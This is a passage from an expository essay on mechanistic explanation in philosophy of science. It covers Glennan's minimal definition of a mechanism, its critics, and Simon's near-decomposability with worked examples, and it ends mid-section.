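# Decomposability and Modularity in Mechanistic Explanation: Glennan's Minimal Definition of a Mechanism

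## What philosophers mean by a mechanism

In philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts that together bring something about. A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a thing does by describing its parts, what each does, and how they fit together. The heart, a standard example, pumps blood because four chambers contract and relax in a precise rhythm while four valves keep the blood from running backwards. Few people would deny that this explains the pumping, but philosophers disagree about what the heart must be like for the explanation to succeed. Some hold that it must be possible, at least in principle, to change what a valve does while the chambers go on working by the same rules as before. Others require only that the heart divide into chambers and valves that together pump the blood. On this second view, how far one part can be changed without changing how the others work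 is a separate question for physiologists to answer, and the answer may be different for a steel pump or for the chemistry of a living cell.

### From laws to mechanisms

The dispute arose within New Mechanism, a movement in the philosophy of science that has treated the search for mechanisms as central to scientific work since the 1990s. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) counts William Bechtel, Carl Craver, Lindley Darden, Peter Machamer and Stuart Glennan among the philosophers who developed it.

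They were reacting against the deductive-nomological model of explanation ("nomological" means having to do with laws), which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. Cummins summarises the model in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*: we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and initial conditions, and we explain a law by deriving it from more fundamental laws. For instance, the law of the simple pendulum follows from Newton's laws of motion, and on this model the derivation explains the pendulum law.

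The model ran into counterexamples. Trigonometry can be used to calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, the calculation does not explain why the pole has that height. Similarly, a sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer's fall does not explain the storm. Both cases seem to lack a connection to causes.

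Biology raised a different difficulty because it has few laws to deduce anything from. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) wrote in *Thinking about Mechanisms* that Ohm's law describes some aspects of how nerve cells signal, but that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Biologists still explain such things. In *Explanation* (2005), Bechtel and Abrahamsen gave an example from cellular respiration, the process by which cells harvest energy from food and store it in the molecule ATP. Suppose it is a law that, in the last phase of respiration, the ratio of oxygen molecules consumed to ATP molecules produced never exceeds one to three. Telling a biologist that this is always so doesn't explain why. Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain it by noting that the main process that forms ATP occurs three times within a sequence of reactions that ends in water. On their view, such a law states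 a robust phenomenon that the mechanism explains.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched the titles of journal articles on protein synthesis and found 302 that contained "mechanism" and none that contained "law". The count shows that biologists take themselves to be looking for mechanisms, but not that mechanisms do the explaining, and the argument rests more on the respiration case. Bechtel and Abrahamsen claimed only that in many cases in the life sciences, and potentially elsewhere, the search for an explanation is a search for a mechanism.

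The word "mechanism" had older associations that New Mechanists did not want. In the seventeenth century, Descartes, Boyle and others hoped to explain all change by the motion of matter and bodies pushing on one another. New Mechanists kept the interest in parts but dropped the restriction to pushing, so their mechanisms can involve attraction, chance or feedback loops. They also worked differently from the logical empiricists, who developed the law-based model and focused chiefly on the logical form of theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), nearly all of New Mechanism goes back to programmes at Chicago and Pittsburgh in the 1970s that taught the history of science alongside its philosophy. People trained there argued from detailed case studies, mostly in biology. This reliance on biological cases probably explains much about the early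 definitions, some of whose requirements suit cells better than landslides.

### Phenomenon, parts, activities and organisation

Machamer and colleagues illustrate their vocabulary with an example from the nervous system. A resting nerve cell has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane, with the inside negative. When a signal arrives at the end of the cell's long fibre, the voltage rises sharply, which neuroscientists call depolarisation. This happens because of a membrane protein called the sodium channel. The signal repels positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped section of the protein, so that section turns and opens a pore. The protein bends, moving hairpin-shaped sections into the pore, and their charges make the channel selective for sodium. Positively charged sodium ions then enter the cell and raise the voltage.

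The **phenomenon** is the behaviour or outcome that the mechanism is responsible for and that the explanation is meant to account for, which here is the depolarisation. The **parts**, which Machamer and colleagues call "entities", are the channel, its corkscrew and hairpins, and the ions. The **activities** are what the parts do, such as repelling, turning, bending and diffusing. Other philosophers call these "operations" or "interactions", terms that differ in emphasis.

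**Organisation** is the arrangement of parts and activities in space, time and causal order on which the phenomenon depends. The channel has to span the membrane, sodium has to be more concentrated outside the cell than inside, and the pore has to open before the ions can move. The philosopher William Wimsatt contrasted organised systems with aggregates. Rearranging the grains in a heap of sand doesn't change its mass, which is the sum of the masses of the grains, but a clock stops if its parts are rearranged.

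Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, a truism that philosophers sometimes call Glennan's Law. What belongs to a mechanism depends on what is relevant to that phenomenon, so a scientist who picks a different phenomenon in the same organism will usually arrive at a different **decomposition** (a division of the system into parts and of its behaviour into the activities of those parts). A mechanism's boundary therefore need not match the boundary of an organ or a cell.

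Scientists find mechanisms by using interventions. An **intervention** is an outside change to one variable that affects other variables only through that one. Suppose a researcher adds a drug that plugs the pore of the sodium channel and does nothing else. If the voltage now fails to rise, she has good evidence that the flow of sodium raises it. If the drug also starved the cell of energy, the result would be much harder to interpret, because the lack of energy might have kept the voltage low. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this idea. Roughly, his account says that one thing causes another if one could change the second by intervening on the first.

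### Causal history and underlying structure

In a 1984 book, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation. An *etiological* explanation answers "Why did this happen?" by giving the causal history of an outcome, while a *constitutive* explanation answers "How does this work?" by describing the internal structure that underlies a behaviour or capacity.

When a balloon swells as it warms, the rise in temperature explains the swelling etiologically, because it came first and caused the swelling. The constitutive explanation is that the gas molecules inside have more energy on average and together strike the rubber with greater force. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from psychology, episodic memory, which is memory for events in one's own life. An etiological explanation of how children acquire it will mention the development of certain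 brain regions and perhaps the way parents talk with their children. A constitutive explanation of how a person who already has the capacity encodes a memory has to describe working parts, what they do and how they are arranged.

Salmon concentrated on causal histories and left constitutive explanation undeveloped, and the New Mechanists made it their main subject. The question of how to divide systems into parts also matters most for this kind of explanation. Someone can explain a case of lung cancer by citing smoking, without describing what tobacco smoke does inside the lung, but a constitutive explanation of how a lung exchanges gases has to decompose the lung into parts. It then matters whether the decomposition is a good one, and what "good" should mean.

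### The definitions of 1996 to 2005

Glennan (1996), in *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, proposed what was arguably the first definition of the new kind. He wrote that a mechanism underlying a behaviour is a complex system that produces the behaviour by the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". The movement had set out to do without laws, but Glennan wanted to explain what causation is, and he gave laws a subordinate place. On his account, all laws except the fundamental ones of physics hold because of mechanisms, and two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them. A law about how heart valves behave would hold because of a mechanism in the valve tissue, that mechanism would have its own laws, and so on down to physics. Critics called his account circular because he defined causation by mechanisms and mechanisms by something causal.

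In 1996, Glennan also required that it be possible in principle to remove a part from its mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. A heart valve easily meets this requirement, but some of the short-lived parts in biochemical mechanisms may not.

Machamer and colleagues objected to the laws in Glennan's definition. In their examples from molecular biology and neurobiology, they could rarely find "direct causal laws" of the sort Glennan had in mind, and they thought that talk of laws and interactions left out how activities produce change. In *Rethinking mechanistic explanation*, Glennan (2002) replaced the laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations". Such a generalisation describes how changing one part will change another, and it is invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions. A generalisation about how a sodium channel responds to voltage could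 qualify even though it fails when the cell gets too hot, so the revised requirement is much easier to meet in biology.

Machamer and colleagues' own definition became the best known, and Franklin-Hall describes their article as one of the most cited in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The definition gives activities as much weight as entities, and they point out that penicillin cures pneumonia only by virtue of what it does. The definition also requires a mechanism to work in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. This regularity requirement applies to the mechanism as a whole, whereas Glennan's laws and generalisations governed interactions between its parts. Several philosophers later objected that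 some mechanisms work only once, or only occasionally. For example, the sequence of failures behind a freak accident seems to explain the accident even if nothing like it ever happens again.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen raised another objection. They feared that talk of starting and finishing conditions encourages scientists to think of mechanisms as linear, when a mechanism inside an organism constantly responds to the larger mechanism around it. They instead defined a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

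The new element was function, which an example from the philosopher Justin Garson illustrates. A dolphin's fin can catch on a fishing net and tangle the animal, but people do not usually describe the fin as a mechanism for getting tangled, because that is not its function. The requirement matches how biologists talk about organs, but it fits less well outside biology. Climate scientists describe the greenhouse effect as a mechanism that traps heat, although neither design nor natural selection gave the atmosphere that function.

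Definitions that required laws, regularity or function each fitted some cases and excluded others. In 2017 Glennan offered a minimal definition that requires none of the three. It defines a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. In 2002, by contrast, Woodward had added a requirement that the generalisation governing each part could be changed independently of the others.

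### Decomposability and modularity

The bare requirement that a system have parts corresponds to **decomposability**, the degree to which a system can be divided into parts that scientists can study largely separately. The economist Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Woodward's demand corresponds to a different property, **causal modularity**, or modularity for short. A system is modular if one causal relation in it can be changed or overridden without changing the others.

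The heart shows how a mechanism can be decomposable even when modularity fails. A physiologist can remove a valve and measure the pressure at which it opens, and can study the muscle of a chamber in much the same way, so the heart is decomposable to a considerable degree. Now suppose that the valve at the entrance to the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood around the body, begins to leak. Some blood flows backwards at every beat, and the ventricle has to take in more to compensate. Modularity allows a change in one part to affect another in this way, as long as the ventricle still responds to a given amount of blood as it did before. After months or years of the extra load, however, the ventricle can enlarge and its muscle weaken, so that it responds differently to the same amount of blood. The change in the valve has then changed how the ventricle works, and modularity has failed,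 although the heart still divides into the same valves and chambers.

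## Glennan's minimal definition, clause by clause

Glennan set out his minimal definition in *The New Mechanical Philosophy* (2017). On this definition, every mechanism is "for a phenomenon" and is made up of entities, or parts, that act and interact. Their activities and interactions have to be "organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson had published an almost identical definition in 2012. They wanted one that would fit astrophysics and the social sciences as well as biology. Glennan shared that aim, but he also wanted to say what kind of thing in the world a mechanism is. On his view, a mechanism exists at a particular place and time, whether or not anyone has described it, and a textbook diagram only represents it.

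Muscle contraction can illustrate the definition's wording. Before a muscle shortens, a nerve signal releases calcium inside its cells, and the calcium uncovers binding sites along thin protein filaments. Small heads on the thicker filaments alongside them grip these sites, swivel and let go, which drags the thin filaments along. Thousands of these sets of filaments sit end to end in each cell, so their tiny movements add up to a visible one.

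### The phenomenon and the parts

The words "for a phenomenon" tie a mechanism to something that happens. A muscle's shortening is one phenomenon, and the warming of the body when the muscle shivers is another. Both depend on the muscle's filaments, but the direction they pull matters a great deal for the shortening and hardly at all for the warmth. The muscle therefore contains two mechanisms that share most of their parts.

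If nothing happens, there is no mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, whose pieces fit together in space without doing anything to one another. An engine on a shelf is a machine, but it isn't a mechanism for turning a wheel while it sits there.

The phenomenon doesn't have to happen more than once. Glennan distinguished phenomena that occur once (such as a particular avalanche), phenomena that recur in a single system (such as the eruptions of a particular geyser) and phenomena that recur across many systems (such as the shortening of muscles). Most earlier work had dealt with recurrent phenomena. Thomas Polger, in a review of *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, counts Glennan's admission of one-off mechanisms and his theory of causation as the two big differences between Glennan and most other New Mechanists.

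Glennan's 2017 definition omits a demanding test for parts that he set in 1996, when he held that a part must have a "robustness and reality" of its own and be able, in principle, to survive removal from the mechanism. Muscle filaments pass this test, since biologists extract them and watch them move on glass. Some chemical reactions in cells are harder to fit, because their steps can include a compound that exists only for an instant, while an enzyme holds it, and would fall apart if removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia says the 1996 test may be too strong for such short-lived parts, and perhaps for the mechanisms of natural selection as well.

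Without the test, the definition doesn't specify what counts as a part, and philosophers have answered that question differently. Some require parts to be nearly decomposable units in Simon's sense. Others start from the activities and count anything that makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon as a part. New Mechanists also generally allow a part to be spread throughout a system.

Franklin-Hall argues that the movement's principles about causes, parts and explanatory levels all "remain promissory notes". She seems right that it has said too little about parts. The minimal definition does not clearly rule out dividing a muscle into one-millimetre cubes, although describing what each cube does would be a poor explanation of how the muscle shortens. Excluding the cubes requires a criterion that the definition does not supply.

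### Activities, organisation and responsibility

Polger lists touching, lacerating, migrating, dropping, failing and dying among the activities that Glennan recognised. These are varied, but for Glennan each produces change. An activity is something an entity does, rather than something that happens to it. Psillos and Ioannidis, in *Mechanisms, Then and Now*, point out that Glennan explained activities by powers, so that a filament that pulls is exercising a power to pull. Glennan also held that nothing produces a change without interacting with something else, which is why the definition mentions interactions as well.

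This part of the definition excludes mere correlations and mere sequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Wednesday follows Tuesday, but Tuesday does not act on Wednesday. The definition also excludes mathematical proofs, because the premises support the conclusion without acting on it. It allows activities governed by chance and activities that work at a distance.

Some biological mechanisms don't fit this picture easily because they work by removing an obstacle. Certain bacteria can make proteins for digesting the sugar lactose, but a repressor (a protein that sits on the DNA) normally blocks the genes for them. When lactose is present, a molecule derived from it binds to the repressor, the repressor comes off the DNA, and the cell starts to make the digestive proteins. In his review of *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, Carl Craver notes that the molecule interacts with the repressor,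 but the repressor then *fails* to interact with the DNA, so no unbroken series of interactions leads from the molecule to the proteins. Glennan replied that we can ignore the arrangement's inner workings and treat it as a productive whole. Craver answers that how we choose to treat something doesn't belong in a theory of what mechanisms really are. His objection mainly challenges Glennan's view that production links every cause to its effect. It is a weaker objection to the definition, since the parts and their interactions together still seem to be responsible for the proteins.

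"Organized" means that the phenomenon depends on how the parts and activities are arranged, not only on what they are. If the filaments in a muscle lay at random angles, their pulls would largely cancel out and the muscle would hardly shorten, even if every head kept gripping and swivelling. But Glennan did not require the arrangement to be orderly. He recognised self-organising mechanisms and networks whose pattern of connections explains the phenomenon, and even the random motion of molecules in a gas can count as organisation if the phenomenon depends on it. The requirement therefore excludes little beyond simple sums of the parts' properties, such as the mass of a heap of sand.

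Machamer and colleagues had written that mechanisms are "productive" of changes. "Responsible for" is vaguer, which is useful because it covers two relations. The nerve signal comes before the muscle's shortening and causes it. The muscle's shortening also *consists in* the shortening of its cells, which doesn't come first and cause it. "Productive" suits the nerve signal better than it suits the cells, while "responsible for" suits both, so one definition can serve etiological and constitutive explanations. Some philosophers extend the phrase to maintaining and controlling, as when the body holds its temperature steady and the phenomenon to be explained is that very little changes.

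The phrase also excludes things inside the muscle that contribute nothing to its shortening, but it gives no method for identifying them. Glennan hinted that we find the relevant features by abstracting from the actual mechanism, or leaving details out. Craver objects that one can just as easily abstract to irrelevant features. A physiologist would normally test whether calcium is relevant by intervening to block it and seeing whether the muscle still shortened. But that method relies on claims about what would happen if things were different, and Glennan wanted such claims to rest on what actually produces what.

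### What Glennan left out

The minimal definition omits at least five conditions that New Mechanists had proposed. Two were Glennan's own, and a third, modularity, came from Woodward (2002) in *What Is a Mechanism?*. The table lists the conditions by date, with the kind of case each would exclude.

| Condition | Proposed by | What it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Parts interact according to direct causal laws | Glennan, 1996 | Interactions that no law describes, such as proteins binding to DNA |
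| Parts could be removed and studied elsewhere | Glennan, 1996 | Compounds that exist only for an instant within a reaction |
| The mechanism works regularly | Machamer and colleagues, 2000 | Mechanisms that work once, or only now and then |
| Modularity | Woodward, 2002 | Systems in which a change to one part alters how another part works |
| The mechanism has a function | Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005 | The greenhouse effect |

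The regularity condition is one example of how counterexamples drove the changes. At many junctions between nerve cells, an arriving signal often fails to release any of the chemical needed to carry it across. Neuroscientists still speak of the mechanism of release, and would do so even for a junction that failed more often than it worked. The regularity condition seems to exclude such a junction.

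Glennan's theory of causation gave him a further reason to give up regularity. He held that causes and effects "must be connected by mechanisms", but some chains of causes occur only once. As Polger points out, it follows that some mechanisms must operate only once, so Glennan could not have kept the regularity condition even if every mechanism in biology had met it. Craver reports a related argument from the book, that whether one event causes another should not depend on what happens at other times and places. If ice on a bend makes a car skid into a wall, the ice caused the crash, whatever other cars have done on other bends.

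Glennan's change of wording since 1996 fits this. His earlier definitions called a mechanism a "complex system", which suggests something that lasts and can act again. Two cars that meet once at a junction are hardly a complex system, but they are entities that interact.

According to Craver, Glennan's catalogue of types of mechanism includes both modular and non-modular ones, so a system can fail Woodward's modularity condition and still be a mechanism. Glennan also described mechanisms as compound things, and held that we should explain what a thing does by the activities and organisation of its parts. That commits him to some division into parts, but sets no minimum for how separable the parts must be. These views don't imply that most mechanisms are non-modular, and they don't explain how decomposability varies.

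The idea that the definition allows "degrees of near-decomposability" comes from the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which attributes this to the absence of Woodward's condition. The entry describes that condition as inspired by Simon and treats modularity and separability as one requirement, but a mechanism can have one without the other, as the damaged heart showed. Strictly, the absence of Woodward's condition allows mechanisms that are not modular, and mechanisms with only weakly separable parts qualify because the definition sets so few requirements for being a part.

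### The case for a common standard

In 2022 Glennan and two co-authors argued that philosophers should adopt the minimal definition as their common standard because a shared starting point would help research. They did not claim to have discovered the true nature of mechanisms or to have settled every borderline case.

Critics had tested the earlier definitions against examples for two decades, and the minimal definition keeps only what survived. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because critics usually complained that the earlier definitions excluded something, and a definition with fewer conditions will almost always do better against that complaint. The minimal definition instead risks including too much.

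They also pointed to the definition's range, from molecular biology to physics and the social sciences, and to its guidance for building mechanistic models. A modeller has to identify a phenomenon, then say which parts account for it, what those parts do, and how they are arranged. Someone who had only a formula relating the rate of nerve signals to muscle force would know from the definition what was still missing.

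Their best argument is probably that people who disagree about deeper questions can share the definition. A philosopher who believes in powers and one who understands causes in terms of interventions can agree that the filaments in a muscle form a mechanism, while still disagreeing about what it is for one filament to pull another. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that terms such as "parts" and "responsible for" can be made concrete "in lax or demanding ways".

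Psillos and Ioannidis deny that the definition is as neutral as this. They argue that anyone who defines mechanisms by entities and activities has to say how entities differ from activities and how activities relate to interactions, and that Glennan's answers led him to a theory of powers that no biologist needs. They propose a "truly minimal" alternative, on which a mechanism is a causal pathway described in the theoretical language of a science. Their main example is apoptosis, a process by which a cell kills itself. Pathologists, developmental biologists and molecular biologists all call it a mechanism, and Psillos and Ioannidis say that all three mean the series of causal steps that ends in the cell's death.

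Psillos and Ioannidis find a precedent in Newton. Huygens accepted that Newton's law of gravity accounted for the motions of the planets, but he still wanted a mechanism for the attraction and proposed a fluid whose rapid circling pushed bodies towards the centre of the Earth. Leibniz complained that gravity without a mechanism was an "unreasonable occult quality". Newton replied, in a letter he never sent, that someone could introduce such a power by giving its law and leave its cause unknown. Psillos and Ioannidis conclude that a causal explanation can succeed without any theory of what causes or mechanisms ultimately are.

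Their proposal fits the study of disease well, since a pathologist who traces the steps from a virus to a failing organ is looking for a pathway. It is less suited to the muscle example, because the shortening of the cells is not a step toward the shortening of the whole muscle. If philosophers want one definition to cover constitutive explanation too, they seem to need to include parts in it. The Newtonian precedent doesn't remove that need, since it shows only that some good causal explanations don't require a mechanism.

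### Is the definition too permissive?

The more common complaint is that the definition covers nearly everything. In 2013, before Glennan's book appeared, John Dupré objected that New Mechanists had made their idea so general that it was trivial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists Woodward among others who have raised the worry. On Polger's reading of the minimal definition, any arrangement of entities and activities counts as a mechanism, however temporary or coincidental, as long as it produces a phenomenon on some occasion, so there must be mechanisms for typos and car accidents.

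A typo seems to meet every condition. A finger slips and presses the key next to the intended one, and the wrong letter appears on the screen. The finger and the keys are entities, slipping and pressing are activities, and the outcome depends on which keys are next to each other. If calling this a mechanism sounds odd, that may be because the word usually suggests something that lasts and could do the same thing again.

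Defenders reply by listing things that are not mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list includes the symmetries studied in physics, the periodic table, logical inferences and fundamental laws. Glennan and his co-authors add that mechanisms are a category distinct from objects, properties and laws. These replies show that the definition excludes some things, but nearly everything on the list is something nobody would have taken for a causal process. The clearest causal exclusion is fundamental causal relations, which by definition have no mechanism beneath them. Among ordinary causal processes, from digestion to bank runs, the definition seems to exclude almost nothing.

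Craver thinks Glennan's concept of a mechanism has content, but that the analysis would have been stronger if Glennan had offered his own examples of things that are not mechanisms. He is also impatient with the critics, who tend to call the concept vacuous unless it excludes their favourite supposed counterexample, such as a self-organising system. A definition can include self-organising systems and still exclude many other things.

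Glennan used "mechanism" to describe a very general feature of the world. The breadth of his definition matters less for that purpose than it would for separating good explanations from bad ones, where a definition that admits typos would be nearly useless. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly describes mechanism as standing for a set of convictions about how causation, composition and organisation help us make sense of things. On that understanding, someone who hears that memory has a mechanism learns very little until a neuroscientist identifies the parts and explains how they work together. Philosophers who care about regular or modular mechanisms can still specify them with an adjective.

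### Is the account of causation circular?

Glennan used mechanisms to explain what causation is. In Craver's summary, one event causes another if and only if there is a mechanism by which the first contributes to producing the second. But a mechanism consists of entities that act and interact, and acting and interacting look like ways of causing things, so the explanation appears circular.

Glennan answered that a causal relation and the causal relations that explain it are at different levels. The nerve signal causes the muscle to shorten through a mechanism that involves calcium and filaments. The calcium affects the filaments through another mechanism, which involves the shapes and charges of protein molecules. At each stage, the productive capacity of the whole derives from the productive capacities of its parts, which are different from its own, so the account never explains a causal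 relation in terms of itself.

This reply removes the circularity but leaves a regress. Polger says the real worry was always whether the account presupposes causal relations *somewhere*, on which all higher-level mechanisms depend. If the chain of mechanisms within mechanisms stops at basic interactions that have no mechanism, then some causation is not mechanistic and the theory is at best incomplete. Glennan allowed that the chain might never end, with mechanisms "all the way down", but Polger considers it risky to rest a theory of causation on that possibility.

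Glennan also considered the possibility of fundamental mechanisms, in which a change to one basic entity would produce a change in another with no further mechanism in between. Polger finds this no more helpful, because it doesn't explain what producing is. Glennan refused to reduce production to any single physical process, such as the transfer of energy, and held that producing change is essential to activities. Polger thinks producing a change is so close to causing one that neither idea can do much to explain the other.

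Craver describes a different response in the book, one that draws on physics. Quantum mechanics doesn't neatly divide the world into separate objects that act on one another. Glennan appealed to decoherence, a process in which a quantum system's contact with its surroundings suppresses its distinctively quantum behaviour, so that approximately ordinary objects emerge. Mechanisms and causation could then begin at the level where distinct things can interact. Craver leaves it to philosophers of physics to judge whether this works. Even if it does, it seems to explain where separate objects come from better than it explains what it is for one object to change another, so Polger's complaint would remain.

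The difficulty is serious for Glennan's theory of causation, but his definition of a mechanism can be kept without that theory. Polger notes that most New Mechanists are happy to take causation as given, and that Craver has explicitly rejected Glennan's account of it. Polger expects few converts to the account and thinks almost everything else in the book holds up well without it. A philosopher who follows Woodward, for instance, can say that calcium affects the filaments because an intervention on the calcium would change what they do. This doesn't define causation in terms of mechanisms, so it can help explain what "activities and interactions" means without starting Glennan's regress.

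## Decomposability: how a system divides into parts

Glennan's definition leaves open how separable a mechanism's parts must be, and Simon supplied the usual way of thinking about that question. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the cubicle temperatures vary. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Several days later, the whole building is almost uniform in temperature.

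### Strong blocks and weak links

Simon described the building with a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each cubicle. Each entry gives the rate at which heat passes between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If cubicles in the same room are listed next to each other, the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and the entries outside the blocks are small or zero. In Simon's illustration, heat passes at a rate of 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and at a rate of 1 or 2 through the walls between rooms. He called a matrix with this pattern nearly decomposable. If every entry outside the blocks were zero, the matrix would be fully decomposable, and the rooms would be separate systems with no heat passing between them.

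**Near-decomposability** is therefore a matter of degree. The more accurate an approximation one wants, the smaller the outside entries must be. For any standard short of perfection, they can be small enough without being zero.

The mathematics came from Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They showed that one can represent a nearly decomposable system as two simpler things added together. One is a set of independent subsystems, one for each block. The other is an "aggregate" system that has a single variable for each block, such as the average temperature of each room. Two results follow:

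- **In the short run**, each part behaves almost independently of what the other parts are doing.
- **In the long run**, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. A room responds to the average temperature of the room next door, and the differences between that room's cubicles hardly matter.

Once the cubicles in each room have settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. The original proof covered only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. This restriction matters because feedback in living things is often far from linear, though later work extended the main results to at least one class of nonlinear systems.

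### Four rooms in a row

A smaller building shows where the two results come from. Suppose it has four rooms of equal size in a row, which start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. Thin walls separate room 1 from room 2 and room 3 from room 4, and a thick wall separates the two pairs. No heat escapes from the building. The table gives the rate per hour at which heat passes between any two rooms.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
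|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Room 1** | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Room 2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Room 3** | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **Room 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Heat flow through a wall changes a room's temperature at a speed equal to the rate times the temperature difference across the wall. At the start, room 1 is 10 degrees warmer than room 2, so it cools by 10 degrees per hour. Room 2 is also 10 degrees warmer than room 3, but heat loss through the thick wall cools it by only 0.1 degrees per hour.

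Within a pair, one room cools as fast as the other warms, so the difference between them shrinks at twice the rate of 1. It therefore falls to about 37% of its starting value in about half an hour, which is called its time constant. After two hours the rooms are at about 25.0, 24.7, 5.3 and 5.0 degrees. Each pair has almost settled at its own average (25 and 5), and very little heat has crossed the thick wall.

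The averages then drift together. Call them A and B. The heat leaving room 2 through the thick wall would cool that room by about 0.01 × (A − B) degrees per hour, but room 1 shares the loss, so the pair's average falls half as fast. The other pair's average rises by the same amount. The gap between the averages therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.01 per hour, with a time constant of about 100 hours:

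A − B ≈ 20 × e^(−t/100), where t is the time in hours.

This formula gives a temperature of 18.68 degrees for the warmer pair after 100 hours. Solving the equations for all four rooms gives an average of 18.71 for that pair, so ignoring the individual rooms introduces an error of about 0.03 degrees. After 500 hours every room is within a tenth of a degree of 15.

The example also shows what "only in an aggregate way" means. If rooms 3 and 4 had both started at 5 degrees instead of 10 and 0, the temperatures in rooms 1 and 2 would have changed in almost the same way, because the average temperature of the cooler pair would have been the same.

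Thinning the middle wall gradually destroys this pattern. The next table gives the slowest and fastest time constants in the example as the middle wall lets more heat through.

| Rate through the middle wall | Slowest | Fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 hours | 0.50 hours |
| 0.1 | 10.5 hours | 0.48 hours |
| 1 | 1.7 hours | 0.29 hours |

At a rate of 0.1, treating each pair as a unit could still give only modest errors. At a rate of 1, all three walls are alike, and the rooms within each pair no longer reach a common temperature while the pairs still differ, so the heat flow provides no basis for treating rooms 1 and 2 as a part.

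Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how accurate the approximation is for systems that involve chance. The accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on the blocks themselves, including how far each resists further division. In the rooms example, thickening the wall between rooms 1 and 2 would stop them from acting as a unit, even if the middle wall stayed the same.

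How a system divides into parts also depends on the timescale. Someone who watches the building for ten minutes has to track four rooms, someone who watches it for a week can treat them as two pairs, and someone who visits once a year will find a single building at 15 degrees. So the question "What are the parts?" may have no answer until we specify how quickly the phenomenon happens.

### The watchmakers

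Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, yet he believed that they are common in nature. In chemistry, for instance, the bonds within a molecule are usually much stronger than the forces between molecules. Simon used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why such systems might be common.

Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so a call costs him only the piece in his hands. Hora prospers and Tempus loses his shop. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells the story with the names the other way round.)

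Simon supposed that the chance of a call while either man is adding a part is one in a hundred. He then compared them in three steps:

1. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus has to complete only one.
2. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average and costs Hora about 5, which is a ratio of 20.
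3. Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a call about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99^1000), while Hora gets through ten parts about nine times in ten (0.99^10). Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Multiplying 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000 gives about 3,600, and Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora. This shortcut overstates the ratio because it counts only five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them succeed and take ten. On average, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts for each finished watch and Hora adds about 1,170, so Tempus still takes about 2,000 times as long.

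Simon warned against taking the figure seriously. He used the parable to argue that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. This can happen without a watchmaker, because parts can come together at random and the stable combinations last long enough to become the material for larger ones. Simon inferred that most of the complex systems we find will be hierarchies, with parts inside parts, because other kinds would not have had time to evolve.

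One objection is that watches don't reproduce and evolution doesn't build an organism by adding one piece after another. Simon's second illustration doesn't involve assembly. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, he will need only about 500, because he can get one dial right and leave it alone while working on the next. Simon wasn't sure which illustration was the better model of evolution. He thought the watches gave a very conservative estimate of the advantage and the safe might exaggerate it.

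Even if the argument about speed is right, it doesn't show that a system's parts stay separable after the system has formed. Mitochondria, which supply cells with most of their energy, are descended from free-living organisms. They are now so closely integrated with the cell that biologists cannot understand how they work without considering the rest of it.

Simon also suggested that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchies, scientists may largely fail to notice or understand them, because working out their behavior would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. The systems that scientists have explained would then tend to be more decomposable than the world as a whole. Simon thought that evolution was "at least half the truth" about why hierarchies seem so common, and he left the rest of the explanation open.

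### Aggregates, components and integrated systems

Simon's condition compares the strength of links. Another approach looks at how a property of the whole depends on its parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, listed four conditions that a property has to meet to be aggregative, or nothing more than a sum or collection of what the parts contribute:

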